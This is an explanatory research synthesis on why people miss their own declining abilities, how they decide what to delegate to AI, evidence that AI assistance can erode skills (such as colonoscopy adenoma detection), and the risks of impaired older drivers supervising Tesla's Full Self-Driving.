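Most decline is too slow to notice. The Americans in Mazzonna and Peracchi's study lost, on average, about a quarter of a word every two years on a 20-word memory test. At that rate, a person loses two and a half words in 20 years but could fairly answer "about the same" at every interview, because each answer compares them only with how they were at the last one. Comparing themselves with friends of the same age doesn't help either, since their friends are slowing down too. McCauley, Van Benthem and colleagues, in *Effective Communication of Driving Feedback*, note that older drivers often have no consistent, objective measure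 of how their driving is changing.

Everyday driving rarely gives drivers a clear sign that their skills have declined. For example, a hypothetical driver changes lanes ten times a week, and one time in 100 another car is in the blind spot. If the driver checks the blind spot a third of the time, they move towards an unseen car about three and a half times a year. If they check only one time in eight, that rises to about four and a half. The decline adds about one close call a year, which the driver may never notice if the other car brakes.

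Sangrar (2020) found that older drivers could be prompted to seek training by a near miss, a crash or insight into their own abilities. Drivers who have had none of these have less reason to look for help.

### Compensation hides the loss

Thinking slows with age while knowledge keeps growing, so an experienced person can often use what they know to reach the same result. An investor who can no longer compare fees quickly may recognise that a fund resembles one they bought years ago. This stops working when a product is unlike anything they have owned.

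Older drivers compensate by avoiding the dark or by using driver assistance systems. These changes may well make them safer, but they also keep drivers from finding out how well they would manage without them. Someone who stopped driving at night at 72 has little idea, at 78, how well they would cope if they had to drive in the dark. Having had no trouble since then tells them little about their skill.

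### What people stand to lose

A person who admits to a decline may have to give up something they depend on. *A Systematic Review of Effective Interventions and Strategies* (Dickerson, Stapleton and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 874 older Americans in which three-quarters found it hard to believe they would ever stop driving. Only 8% had planned at all for life without driving. Australians aged 68 to 72 expected, on average, to drive for another 13 years.

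The fear is reasonable. Older people who have cut back or stopped driving are at higher risk of depression and loneliness, although poor health may cause both. Those who stop voluntarily tend to cope better.

Söllner and Florack (2019) suggest that self-serving biases might keep older drivers from seeing when they should stop, so they think feedback from relatives could be valuable. The evidence that drivers are protecting their self-image is indirect, because a man who cannot picture himself without a car may never have thought about giving it up.

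### When illness removes insight

Brain disease can also take away people's insight into their own decline, as in anosognosia, but often only partly. Zakrajsek, Molnar and Eby (2019), in *Differences in Self-Regulation Between Older Drivers With and Without Dementia*, compared 16 drivers with dementia to 36 healthy ones. The drivers with dementia rated their memory and their ability to concentrate on several things at once lower than the healthy drivers rated theirs, and they did worse on tests of memory and complex reactions. All of them were still driving, so the sample missed people whose awareness had led them to stop. People who know their memory is poor also may not conclude that they drive badly.

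Tsouvala and colleagues surveyed 117 Greek drivers with mild cognitive impairment. The drivers' confidence was high, but the older ones felt less certain about handling demanding conditions.

The stroke survivors whom Schlueter and colleagues studied still overrated their driving six months after the stroke. Four months of ordinary life had not corrected their view. The researchers gave them their results only when the study ended, so the study did not test whether feedback would help.

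### How much of the overconfidence is a statistical artefact?

Studies that compare self-ratings with test results often find that the worst performers overrate themselves most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. Critics object that noisy tests would produce this pattern even if everyone knew their own ability perfectly.

Suppose that drivers' true ability averages 70 points with a standard deviation of 10, that luck on the day of a road test raises or lowers scores with the same spread, and that every driver knows and honestly reports their true ability. Half of the variation in scores is then luck. Drivers who score 50 typically have a true ability of 60 and lost the other 10 points to bad luck. They correctly rate themselves at 60 but look overconfident by 10 points. Drivers who score 90 typically rate themselves at 80 and look modest. This is regression to the mean. An extreme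 score is partly luck, so the ability behind it is usually closer to the average.

The objection is sound, and it weakens any claim that poor performers are especially bad at judging their own ability. To test that claim, researchers could group people by their scores on one test and measure their overconfidence on a second, so that bad luck on the first test does not make them look more overconfident than they are.

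Noise does not explain why self-ratings and results are so weakly related, however. In the example, they would still correlate at 0.71. The general rule is

> observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the ratings)

where reliability is the share of the variation that is not noise. If the ratings were as noisy as the test, at 0.5 each, perfect self-knowledge would produce a correlation of 0.5. The New Zealand family doctors' ratings of their own knowledge correlated with their scores at only about 0.2, which would correct to 0.4. That is better than it looked and still poor. A correlation of zero, which several of the driving studies came close to, stays at zero after the correction, though a study of drivers who are all about equally good will find no correlation whatever they know about themselves. The newly qualified private pilots come out well: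 their ratings after a flight correlated at 0.69 with how they flew.

Luck also averages out across a group. In Schlueter's study, stroke survivors as a group overrated their driving. Regression to the mean cannot explain this, because the researchers selected them for having had a stroke, not for failing a test.

In Mazzonna and Peracchi's study of household wealth, people classed as unaware of their memory loss ended up much worse off than people with no memory loss. Noise in the memory test would tend to shrink that gap. If most of the unaware group had merely had a bad day on the test, the two groups' finances should have looked alike.

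### Showing investors their memory scores

In September and October 2025, Mazzonna and colleagues tested whether feedback changes what people plan to do with their money. About 2,400 members of the American Association of Individual Investors completed their survey. The respondents were 73 years old on average, 93% were men, and a quarter had more than $5 million in financial wealth.

Respondents first rated their memory on a scale from poor to excellent. They then saw eight words for two seconds each and picked out the ones they remembered from a longer list. The researchers classed people as unaware if they rated their memory very good or excellent but recognised five words or fewer, which was true of 11.5% of respondents. The researchers labelled everyone else aware, though most of these people had no sign of a poor memory.

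Respondents' ratings of their own memory were only weakly related to their scores. About 59% of those who recognised five words or fewer called their memory very good or excellent, compared with 66% of those who recognised more. If the ratings had been unrelated to the scores, about 13% of respondents would have counted as unaware, which is close to the actual figure. Because the test used only eight words, a moment's distraction could also put someone with a good memory in the unaware group.

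The researchers then randomly assigned respondents to see their own score, a short warning that memory decline can lead to large financial losses, both, or neither. Finally, they asked people what they would do if they noticed signs of decline in themselves, such as forgetting passwords or failing at simple sums. The one in five who had already noticed such signs reported what they had done. The table gives the share choosing each response, calculated from the estimated effects.

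| Response | Group | Saw neither | Saw the warning | Saw their score | Saw both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get help from a professional adviser | Unaware | 51% | 63% | 69% | 68% |
| | Everyone else | 63% | 65% | 62% | 69% |
| Take less investment risk | Unaware | 28% | 33% | 47% | 43% |
| | Everyone else | 38% | 39% | 39% | 36% |

When people saw their scores, willingness to use an adviser rose 19 percentage points more among unaware people than among everyone else. The difference was 18 points for taking less risk.

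These estimates are imprecise because only about 260 unaware people answered the question, and they were split between four groups. The true difference for advisers could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 37 points. The warning had no clear effect, but it may still have had one. Its estimated effect on the use of an adviser was 9 points larger for unaware people than for everyone else, and the margin of error includes both zero and 19. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a personal score works, but weak evidence that it works better than a warning.

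The researchers also tried three other definitions of unawareness. Under all three, the effect on using an adviser persisted, at 16 to 33 points, but the effect on risk was no longer statistically significant.

Before answering for themselves, respondents advised a fictional friend, John, a successful 70-year-old investor showing the same kind of signs. Seeing their own score did not make unaware people more likely to send John to an adviser, so they seem to have taken it as information about themselves and not about ageing in general. Among people who saw neither message, 77% told John to get professional help, but only 64% of those who had noticed no decline said they would get it themselves. Some may have had good reasons, such as a financially capable spouse, but the gap may also arise because people guard their own independence more closely than a friend's.

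The main weakness is that most of the choices were hypothetical and people made them minutes after seeing the score. Nobody checked whether anyone later hired an adviser. The respondents were also rich, highly educated, mostly male members of an association for people who invest for themselves. A widow living on a small pension might react differently, and might not be able to afford an adviser.

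A noisy test can also mislead. Some people with good memories saw low scores, which may have made them more likely to pay for help they didn't need. Repeating the test on another day would be an easy way to catch many of those cases.

### Showing drivers their own mistakes

Trials with drivers measured behaviour instead of intentions. In Lavallière's study, all 22 drivers had three individual refresher lessons, which explained why they should check their blind spot. Nearly all of them practised in a simulator. Ten of the 22, chosen at random, also watched video of their own head and eye movements alongside the car's position. When they had missed a check, a researcher demonstrated the right way and had them drive that stretch again.

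On the road afterwards, the drivers who had seen the video checked their blind spot in 64.9% of lane changes, up from 32.3%. The other drivers' rate went from 12.5% to 13.8%, even though they had heard the same advice three times. The video group had started out ahead by chance. Regression to the mean would have lowered their rate, so it can't explain their improvement, but they may have been more open to the message to begin with. The study took less than two weeks, so it cannot show whether the habit lasted.

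*The effect of active versus passive training strategies* (Romoser and Fisher, 2009) reports a similar result for turns at junctions. Practice with feedback in a simulator nearly doubled how often drivers looked for hazards, including on real roads, while instruction alone had no effect. Individual feedback also changed drivers' opinions of their own ability, which matters for delegation because drivers tend to limit their driving according to how well they think they drive.

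Vrkljan, Sangrar and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Driving of Community-Dwelling Older Canadians*, ran a randomised trial in which some drivers watched a video with feedback on their own driving. According to Sangrar, the others watched a general video about growing older at home. Four weeks later, the drivers who received feedback made about ten fewer errors on the road than before, while the others made slightly more.

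Other kinds of feedback and training have done less well. Lavallière's team cites a study of 884 older drivers who took a classroom course and had no fewer crashes afterwards. The systematic review *Are interventions effective at improving driving in older drivers?* favours training with specific individual feedback. It also includes a trial in which adding simulator practice to mental exercises made drivers worse at adapting their speed and controlling the car. In *The Effects of an In-vehicle Collision Warning System*, warnings did not reduce the number of hazardous events among older drivers. A warning alerts the driver to an immediate problem but doesn't identify the habit that led to it.

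People also care whom the feedback compares them with. The University of Sheffield's *New research project highlights the potential of telematics* reports that older drivers accepted comparisons with all drivers but strongly rejected comparisons with "older drivers". Comparison with all drivers is also safer, because comparison with one's own age group can hide a decline, as it can for surgeons.

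NeuRA's *The Better Drive Trial* in Sydney could show which part of driver training matters. It assigns about 200 drivers over 65 to classroom lessons, lessons with individual feedback, or both plus two sessions on the road with an instructor. It tests their driving after three and twelve months.

### Help with giving up the car

Feedback that improves someone's driving may delay the day they stop, which is appropriate if they now drive safely. There is less evidence for programmes that instead prepare people to stop driving.

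Sasaki, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Proactive Driving Transition Class on Extending Safe Driving*, combined the two aims in a free monthly class in Chitose, Japan, for drivers aged 65 and over. Participants practised spotting hazards, talked about life without a car and could take a road assessment with a driving instructor. Of the 71 people who attended at least five sessions in a year, 48 said they felt more confident about continuing to drive and 40 said they had begun to think about when to give up their licence, so at least 17 said both. Only 16 had tried public transport for a trip they usually made by car.

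The 29 participants who took the road assessment twice, a year apart, scored clearly better the second time. No comparison group took the assessment, and the route was the same both times, so familiarity may explain some of the gain. The 29 were also a minority of the 75 who took the assessment at least once, and struggling drivers may have been less likely to come back. Participants' reaction times and general mental abilities did not change significantly.

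Coxon, Chevalier and colleagues ran a larger trial, with 380 Australians aged 75 and over (*Effects of a safe transportation educational program for older drivers*). An occupational therapist met each person in the programme twice to discuss safe ways of getting around. According to Medical Xpress (2017), people in the programme were more than one and a half times as likely as the others to adjust when and where they drove. A follow-up four years later found that they were more likely to drive only in their local area, but found no difference in total distance driven or in crashes.

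Dickerson and colleagues searched nine databases for controlled trials of programmes that help people cope with giving up driving, and found the same three that a review had found in 2017. All three had small samples, high dropout or both. In the Australian trial, 131 people who had stopped driving or planned to stop within a year either took a six-week programme or waited for it. Those who took it were going out more often when it ended, but Sasaki and colleagues note that this benefit had disappeared three months later, and conclude that people need sustained support.

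The Canadian trial gave people with dementia and their carers a 16-week support group, and participants were less depressed afterwards than those in an ordinary Alzheimer's group. But the researchers did not assign people at random, and most of the other differences were not statistically significant.

In the American trial, relatives of drivers with cognitive impairment became more confident about dealing with the subject of driving after attending four two-hour sessions. Relatives who received only written materials gained no more confidence than those who received nothing. Training relatives may be the only practical option when a driver can no longer recognise the problem.

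## How do people choose between themselves and an AI, and does using AI distort the choice?

In experiments, people sensibly delegate more to an AI when they doubt themselves and when they think the AI is accurate. They still delegate badly, because their confidence poorly predicts which answers they will get wrong. Working with AI improves people's results but not their judgement of those results, and it may weaken the skill they would need to work alone.

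### When the AI chooses who does the work

In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) had people and an AI classify items, a task the AI did better. In some conditions people could pass items to the AI, and in others the AI could pass items to people. The combined results beat the AI working alone only when the AI delegated. Delegating improved the AI's results even when the people receiving the items were poor at the task, but it did not improve people's results.

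The researchers attribute this to a lack of "metaknowledge", meaning that people could not assess their own abilities correctly. People who delegate the items they feel unsure about benefit little if they feel unsure about the wrong ones. Distrust of the AI did not explain the result. Participants seemed to appreciate its help and tried consistently to follow a sound strategy. The researchers see the lack of metaknowledge as a more basic limit than reluctance to use AI, because people are not conscious of it.

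The direction of delegation matters. Suppose an AI classifies 80 of 100 items correctly, but only 8 of the 20 it is least certain about. If it passes those 20 to a person who gets half of them right, the total rises to 82. The person improves the total by getting more than 40% of those items right, even though they are much worse than the AI overall.

Suppose a person who gets 60 of the 100 right keeps the 50 they feel surest about and hands over the rest. If their confidence is unrelated to their accuracy, they get 30 of their 50 right, the AI gets 40 of the other 50, and the total is 70. They would do better to hand over everything. To match the AI working alone, they would need to get 40 of their surest 50 right.

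### How much confidence reveals

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) measured how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. They gave participants in the United States 20 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test. In their second study, 207 people worked without AI and got 9.7 right on average. These participants' confidence in each answer, rated from 0 to 100, averaged 78 when they were right and 73 when they were wrong.

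The researchers also measured sensitivity as the chance that a participant was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. The average participant scored 61%, while guessing would give 50%.

ChatGPT, running a 2024 model, got 68% of the same questions right by itself. If confidence ratings follow bell curves, a person who is right half the time and has a sensitivity of 61% will be right on about 58% of the questions in their surest half and about 67% in their surest tenth. So even on their surest two questions out of 20, they would do no better than ChatGPT, assuming it does equally well on the questions people find easy and the ones they find hard. If it does better on the easy ones, the person has even less reason to answer those themselves. A person who beats the AI overall would have more to gain from choosing which questions to delegate.

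### What moves people to delegate

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* tested what drives the choice. Each of 240 American participants answered 30 questions, ten each on checking grammar, planning a trip and interpreting pictures. For each question, they either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer. They also repeatedly rated, from 0 to 100, their confidence in themselves and how likely they thought the AI was to be right. The researchers fixed the AI's accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for pictures.

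People who felt more confident delegated less. In a logistic regression, ten extra points of self-confidence lowered the odds of delegating by about 10% (coefficient −1.08). With belief in the AI held constant, the same increase lowered the odds by 14% (−1.54). Ten extra points of belief in the AI raised the odds by about 21% (+1.92).

Someone who is equally likely to delegate or not would have about a 42% chance of delegating if they were 20 points more confident in themselves, and about a 59% chance if they instead thought the AI was 20 points more accurate. These participants shifted gradually, whereas people who always chose whichever they thought more accurate would switch abruptly once they rated the AI above themselves.

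On these figures, a person who delegated 50% of the time and then noticed a 20-point fall in their own ability would delegate 58% of the time, or 54% if they noticed only half of the fall. The calculation is rough, because the researchers did not alter anyone's confidence and the link between confidence and delegation partly reflects differences between people.

Participants in the experiment also saw the correct answer after every question, which rarely happens in everyday life. Before the first question of each task, when they had only a general opinion of themselves to rely on, their confidence did not clearly predict whether they would delegate, but the estimate was imprecise, so a modest effect is still possible.

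People also carry their opinion of an AI from one task to the next. If someone rated the AI ten points higher at the end of one task, they rated it about three points higher at the start of the next, even though its accuracy differed between the tasks. So someone whose AI agent pays their bills without mistakes may trust it too readily with their investments.

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), 200 people planned events such as a camping trip and could ask an AI for advice. Those who asked were less confident in themselves and more confident in the AI. Koch cites an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have taken.

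Koch also cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which people with more confidence in their own abilities put more effort into evaluating the AI's work, while those who trusted the AI more put in less. Overconfident people may therefore delegate too little to AI, but be more willing to check the work they do delegate.

### Would people delegate more if they got worse?

The multi-task study varied the AI's accuracy, not the participants' competence, so it resembles relative decline. To test real decline, researchers could temporarily lower people's ability, for example by depriving them of sleep or giving them a second task at the same time, and see whether they delegate more questions to the AI.

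If the coefficients above hold, losing skill will change what people delegate only to the extent that they notice the loss. The sleep-deprivation experiment by Sundelin's team already measured how well tired people judge themselves, so adding an AI they could delegate to would test this.

These experiments are also weak evidence about older people's reliance on automated advice. Participants averaged 42 years old in the multi-task study and about 40 in the first study by Fernandes and colleagues. Colombatto and colleagues recruited adults of all ages, including people over 75, but pooled their results, and the average age was 47. An 80-year-old may differ from these participants in how much they trust a machine and in how they see themselves.

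The experiment that showed American investors their memory scores is more relevant. It suggests that how people judge their own ability also affects delegation among those in their seventies, although the adviser was human and the choice was mostly hypothetical.

### Better scores, the same overconfidence

In the first study by Fernandes and colleagues, 246 people had to consult ChatGPT on every question. On average, they got 13.0 out of 20 right, compared with 9.5 in an earlier sample of 3,543 people who had worked without AI. They thought they had got 16.5 right. The gain and the overestimate were both about 3.5 points, though the researchers describe them as three and four.

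Participants also did slightly worse than ChatGPT alone, which averaged 13.65. When asked how they had used it, 59% described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer.

It would be easy to conclude that AI makes people overconfident. The second study, which included a group without AI, does not support that.

| Group | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate of own score | Overestimate |
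|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with AI | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second study, with AI | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second study, without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

In the second study, using AI raised people's scores and their estimates of those scores by about the same amount. The researchers had promised a bonus for accurate estimates, so carelessness is less likely to explain the error. In the first study, people using AI appeared about twice as biased as an earlier sample, but that sample had taken the test years before in a different experiment, which makes the second study's comparison fairer.

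AI did change who overestimated themselves. Without AI, the weakest participants overrated themselves by much more than the strongest, which is the Dunning-Kruger pattern. This pattern largely disappeared when participants used AI, and a statistical model that allowed for noise found no sign of it. One reason may be that ChatGPT made everyone's results similar. In the first study, more than half of the participants scored 14, 15 or 16, so a score in that range reveals very little about a person's skill.

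People who rated their own technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores by more. The correlation was about 0.2 in both studies, so self-rated understanding accounted for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Participants assessed their own AI literacy, and people who rate themselves generously on one questionnaire probably do so on others, which could explain some of the correlation. The result is poor evidence that learning about AI harms people's judgement, but it gives no reason to think that it helps. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that such literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI.

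### Mistaking joint work for one's own

A person who overrates what they produced with an AI may still judge their unaided ability fairly well. Fernandes and colleagues asked their first group how many questions they would have got right alone. The average answer was 11.6 both before and after the test, so using ChatGPT did not change people's opinion of their unaided ability. They did overrate the AI, which they thought would have got 17.7 right by itself.

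Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, found something similar with fractions. They had 704 British adults practise ten problems and then take a six-problem test without help. In practice, participants with an AI assistant got 77% right and those without one got 68%. On the test, the two groups got 62% and 65% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants also predicted their scores before the test. Their predictions were too low on average, and having had the AI made no significant difference to them.

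Participants were warned that they would take the test without AI, so they had a reason to keep the AI's contribution separate from their own. Many people who use AI at work have no such reason.

There is also evidence that people's confidence in themselves can be hard to separate from their confidence in the AI. In Colombatto's second experiment, 300 people planned an event, and a randomly chosen group of them saw AI advice. Those who saw it came away more confident in both the AI and themselves. The researchers had removed an important step from each of the AI's plans, and people who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans but often missed that step. Some of the added confidence may be justified, since participants were asked how confident they had felt in planning the event, and they had planned it with help.

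One explanation is that AI removes the experience of struggling. A person working alone gets stuck, rereads and starts again, and this warns them that the task is hard for them. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes how quick, fluent answers weaken these signals, so people accept answers they would otherwise have checked.

Koch argues that people then judge themselves by the quality of the finished work. People may also take on the AI's confidence directly. In one experiment Koch cites, participants' confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence the AI expressed, and stayed there after the AI was removed.

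The best evidence over a longer period comes from a field experiment with nearly 1,000 students, which Koch and Maier et al. both discuss. Over a school term, students with unrestricted access to an AI did 48% better on practice problems, but then did 17% worse than the comparison group on an exam without it. They did not recognise that their performance had suffered. But these students were still learning the material, so they failed to gain a skill rather than losing one they already had.

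### The endoscopists

Better evidence on lost skill comes from doctors who were experienced before they used AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopies. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

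The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on for some days and off for others at random. This let the researchers compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

| Colonoscopies | Patients | Share with an adenoma found |
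|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, AI switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, AI switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 10.5. It fell at all four centres, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study's main weakness is that the centres' patient load rose at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking as they withdrew the instrument, which would have helped show whether they hurried.

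The last row of the table adds to this doubt. In randomised trials, this kind of AI raises the detection rate by about 8 points on average. If the only change had been that doctors got worse without the AI, the rate with it should have been higher than the old 28.4%. It was 25.3%, although the shortfall could be chance. If it wasn't, either the patients or the working conditions had changed, or the doctors had become less careful even with the AI on. The researchers prefer an explanation based on the AI, and suggest that trials may overstate its benefit by comparing it with doctors whom it has already made worse.

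Regression to the mean is a smaller problem. It could explain why the centres with the highest starting rates fell furthest, since those rates may have been partly luck. But it cannot explain a fall in the average across all four centres unless the researchers had picked them for their high rates.

Even if the AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. The doctors still worked without AI on about half of their cases, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built over 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to the AI's support become less motivated and less focused without it. A lapse of attention might be quicker to reverse than pilots' loss of hand-flying skill, but a missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient whatever the cause.

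Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American in 2026 that more studies are needed to confirm the effect. Budzyń and colleagues call for trials in which the same doctors switch between working with and without AI, which would address most of the objections.

An individual endoscopist probably could not have noticed the change. On average, each did about 34 colonoscopies with the AI off in those three months. A fall from 28.4% to 22.4% means finding adenomas in about eight of those patients instead of ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A missed adenoma also gives no sign at the time and may never be discovered.

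### How the loss stays hidden

Together, these findings suggest a loop. A person who uses AI practises less, so their skill falls. They don't notice because the AI keeps the results good. As their skill falls, the case for handing over the whole task gets stronger, but they have no reason to consider it.

An invented example shows how complete the concealment can be. A bookkeeper uses an AI to sort invoices and corrects the errors she spots. The table applies the checking model from Huang's team, in which she must notice an AI error and fix it correctly.

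| | At the start | Three years later, same AI | Three years later, improved AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her accuracy working alone | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| AI's accuracy working alone | 95% | 95% | 97% |
| Share of AI errors she notices | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Accuracy together | 97.3% | 95.7% | 97.4% |
| Points added by her checking | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Her own error rate has tripled, from 10% to 30%. If the AI stays the same, her results with it get slightly worse, which she might notice if she kept careful records. If the AI improves, her results get slightly better, and she could reasonably say that she had never done the job so well. But her checking now adds less than a fifth of what it used to, so she has much less reason to spend time on it. She will probably find out how much her own accuracy has fallen when the AI is unavailable and she has to do the invoices herself.

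The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Disuse clearly erodes pilots' skills, but the endoscopy study only suggests that AI does the same to doctors. The masking follows mostly from arithmetic and will happen wherever people see only the combined result. It is less certain that people treat that result as a measure of their own ability, because participants in the short experiments often distinguished the two. Even if people do distinguish them, the loop needs only that the bookkeeper lack a recent record of working alone.

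Feedback can also reduce people's reliance on AI. In the fractions experiment, some participants saw a short note after each problem describing how they had used the AI and what that meant for their practice. Their odds of asking for a complete answer were about half those of participants who got no feedback, and their odds of getting a test question right were about 50% higher. Giving people fewer points when they took more help had no detectable effect on either outcome.

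People can see from such notes how much they are practising, but not how good they still are. For that they need to do some of the work unaided and record their results, as the Polish centres did by switching the AI off on random days. But on those days the doctors found adenomas in about three fewer patients per hundred than on days with the AI, a gap that could be chance in this study but fits the benefit seen in larger trials.

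## What happens when the driver is impaired and the car still needs supervision?

Some older Americans who no longer trust themselves to drive are buying cars that do most of the driving. Many choose a Tesla with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a subscription feature that steers, brakes, changes lanes and makes turns on ordinary roads. According to Landymore (2026), in *Elderly People Who Can't Drive Safely Anymore Are Buying Teslas*, Tesla added the word "Supervised" after California's motor vehicle department sued it for misleading advertising. The driver must still stay alert enough to take over at once. The decline that leads someone to buy FSD may also leave them unable to supervise it.

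### From a crash to a new car

In November 2026 NPR reported on one such owner, aged 89. Some small collisions and then a serious crash made her see her limits. Her son suggested a Tesla, and she now thinks the car drives more safely than she does.

She changed her mind only after a serious crash, probably because a driver can blame each small collision on a tight parking space or somebody else. Hardly any of the LongROAD drivers who gave up driving named a crash as the main reason. Her son's involvement is more typical, since relatives start most conversations about an older person's driving.

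His suggestion was also easier to accept than giving up the keys. She could hand over most of the driving while keeping her car and the freedom to go where she liked, so under the delegation rule, both the burden of handing over and the loss of control were small. People who would refuse to stop driving may accept this arrangement much sooner.

Her last step was to compare her own driving with the car's. That is the right comparison for a full handover, but this car still needs supervision, so she needs to know how well she and the car drive together. She can't learn that from the crash or from her honest opinion of her own driving.

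Other owners describe similar reasons. *Forget rideshare. How seniors are using Teslas for transportation* (Payne, 2026) describes Dick Amacher, a 78-year-old retired engineer who uses FSD for 98% of his driving and calls it "as good a driver as I am". He says it spots stop signs behind low branches before he does. *Elon Musk Keeps Pitching Tesla Self-Driving As Safer For Seniors* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports that some residents of The Villages, a retirement community in Florida, use FSD on nearly every trip. A video that Tesla endorsed features a 71-year-old who bought a Tesla truck with FSD and says, "My eyes are getting bad."

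Nobody has good figures on how many people buy the cars for this reason. Landymore reports that Johnathon Ehsani, a public health researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told *Fast Company* that how people use these vehicles is "completely wide open".

### Why watching can be harder than driving

Driving gives a person something to do every second, which helps hold their attention. Someone supervising the car may have nothing to do for an hour and then have to act within seconds. Pilots have the same difficulty. MobileSyrup's *New Tesla notification suggests drowsy drivers use Full Self-Driving* describes how they become complacent after long periods on automation and miss its malfunctions.

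Supervising also leaves less time to react. In an invented example, a car on FSD approaches a stationary vehicle at 60 mph and would normally start braking five seconds before reaching it. Until then, the supervisor has no sign that anything is wrong. Hard braking from 60 mph takes about 50 metres, which the car covers in two seconds at that speed, so she has about three seconds to notice the car isn't slowing and press the pedal. She stops with room to spare if she needs two seconds, but hits the vehicle at about 28 mph if she needs three and a half.

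Now suppose the same woman, still slow to react, is driving herself and sees the vehicle eight seconds away. She doesn't have to wait to see what the car will do, so even if she takes three and a half seconds to respond, she can brake gently and stop in time. She could protect herself on FSD by stepping in before she knows whether the car will brake, but then she is doing much of the driving.

Experiments on older drivers taking over from automation give mixed results. Körber, Gold and colleagues (2016), in *The influence of age on the take-over of vehicle control in highly automated driving*, tested 36 people aged 28 or under and 36 aged 60 or over in a motorway simulator. The older drivers took over as quickly as the younger ones but braked harder and more often. Li, Blythe and colleagues (2018), in *Investigation of Older Driver's Takeover Performance in Highly Automated Vehicles in Adverse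 Weather Conditions*, found that older drivers responded more slowly and controlled the car less well afterwards. Snow and fog made takeovers worse.

Both results probably overstate how well an 89-year-old would supervise FSD. Most of the older participants were much younger than she is, and people who have recently had a serious crash are unlikely to volunteer for such a study. The simulated cars also alerted drivers to take over, whereas a car on FSD can make a mistake without alerting the driver.

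### When the car gives no warning

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system over crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare or airborne dust. FSD relies on cameras alone and is supposed to detect when their view is poor and alert the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it failed to detect the problem or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla told NHTSA that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine.

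In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for more data, writing in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) that the drivers may not have known that FSD was struggling or that it was up to them to prevent a crash. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that about 3.2 million vehicles are covered and that this stage usually comes before a recall.

Older owners often find it hard to drive into the sun, and glare is a particular concern because it affects them and the cameras at the same time. A supervisor helps most when she can see what the car can't. If low sun blinds both, her average performance over a year of clear days is a poor guide to whether she would prevent a crash in those conditions.

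A second investigation concerns sudden mistakes in ordinary conditions. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Some cars ran red lights, sometimes after stopping for them, and others moved into oncoming lanes. The agency is asking whether drivers had enough time to respond. Nine months later, Amacher told his interviewer that the car "will not go through a red light". The software may have improved by then, and his own car may never have run a red light, but a driver who believes the car can't do so has little reason to be ready to brake.

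### What Tesla tells drivers

In July 2026 Tesla published a customer story, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Helps a Customer Maintain Independence*, about a 93-year-old woman who had just received a car with FSD. She can now get to appointments, run errands and visit her son, who lives 400 miles away. According to a footnote, the driver must stay attentive and ready to take over at any time. On the trip to her son, that would mean watching the road for nearly seven hours at 60 mph.

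Tesla has also suggested Full Self-Driving (FSD) to drivers just after the car has found them to be impaired. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Now Recommends Sleepy Drivers Try FSD* (2025) reports that on 11 September 2025 a hacker who studies Tesla's software posted two new messages from an update. One read "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD." The other told drivers who drifted out of their lane to let FSD assist. A screenshot described by InsideEVs appears to show that drivers could turn on FSD by pulling down on the message.

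In the *Driver Drowsiness Warning* section of the owner's manual, Tesla instead writes that drivers who see the alert "may consider stopping and resting before continuing".

The messages are partly defensible, because a drowsy driver on a motorway can't stop immediately, and a car that stays in its lane is safer for the next few miles than one that wanders. FSD also uses a cabin camera to check whether the driver is paying attention. It gives escalating warnings and, if the driver doesn't respond, slows the car to a stop, whereas an ordinary car with a sleeping driver leaves the road. The messages would have been much easier to defend if they had suggested using FSD to reach the next rest area, but "Stay focused" implies that the driver can carry on.

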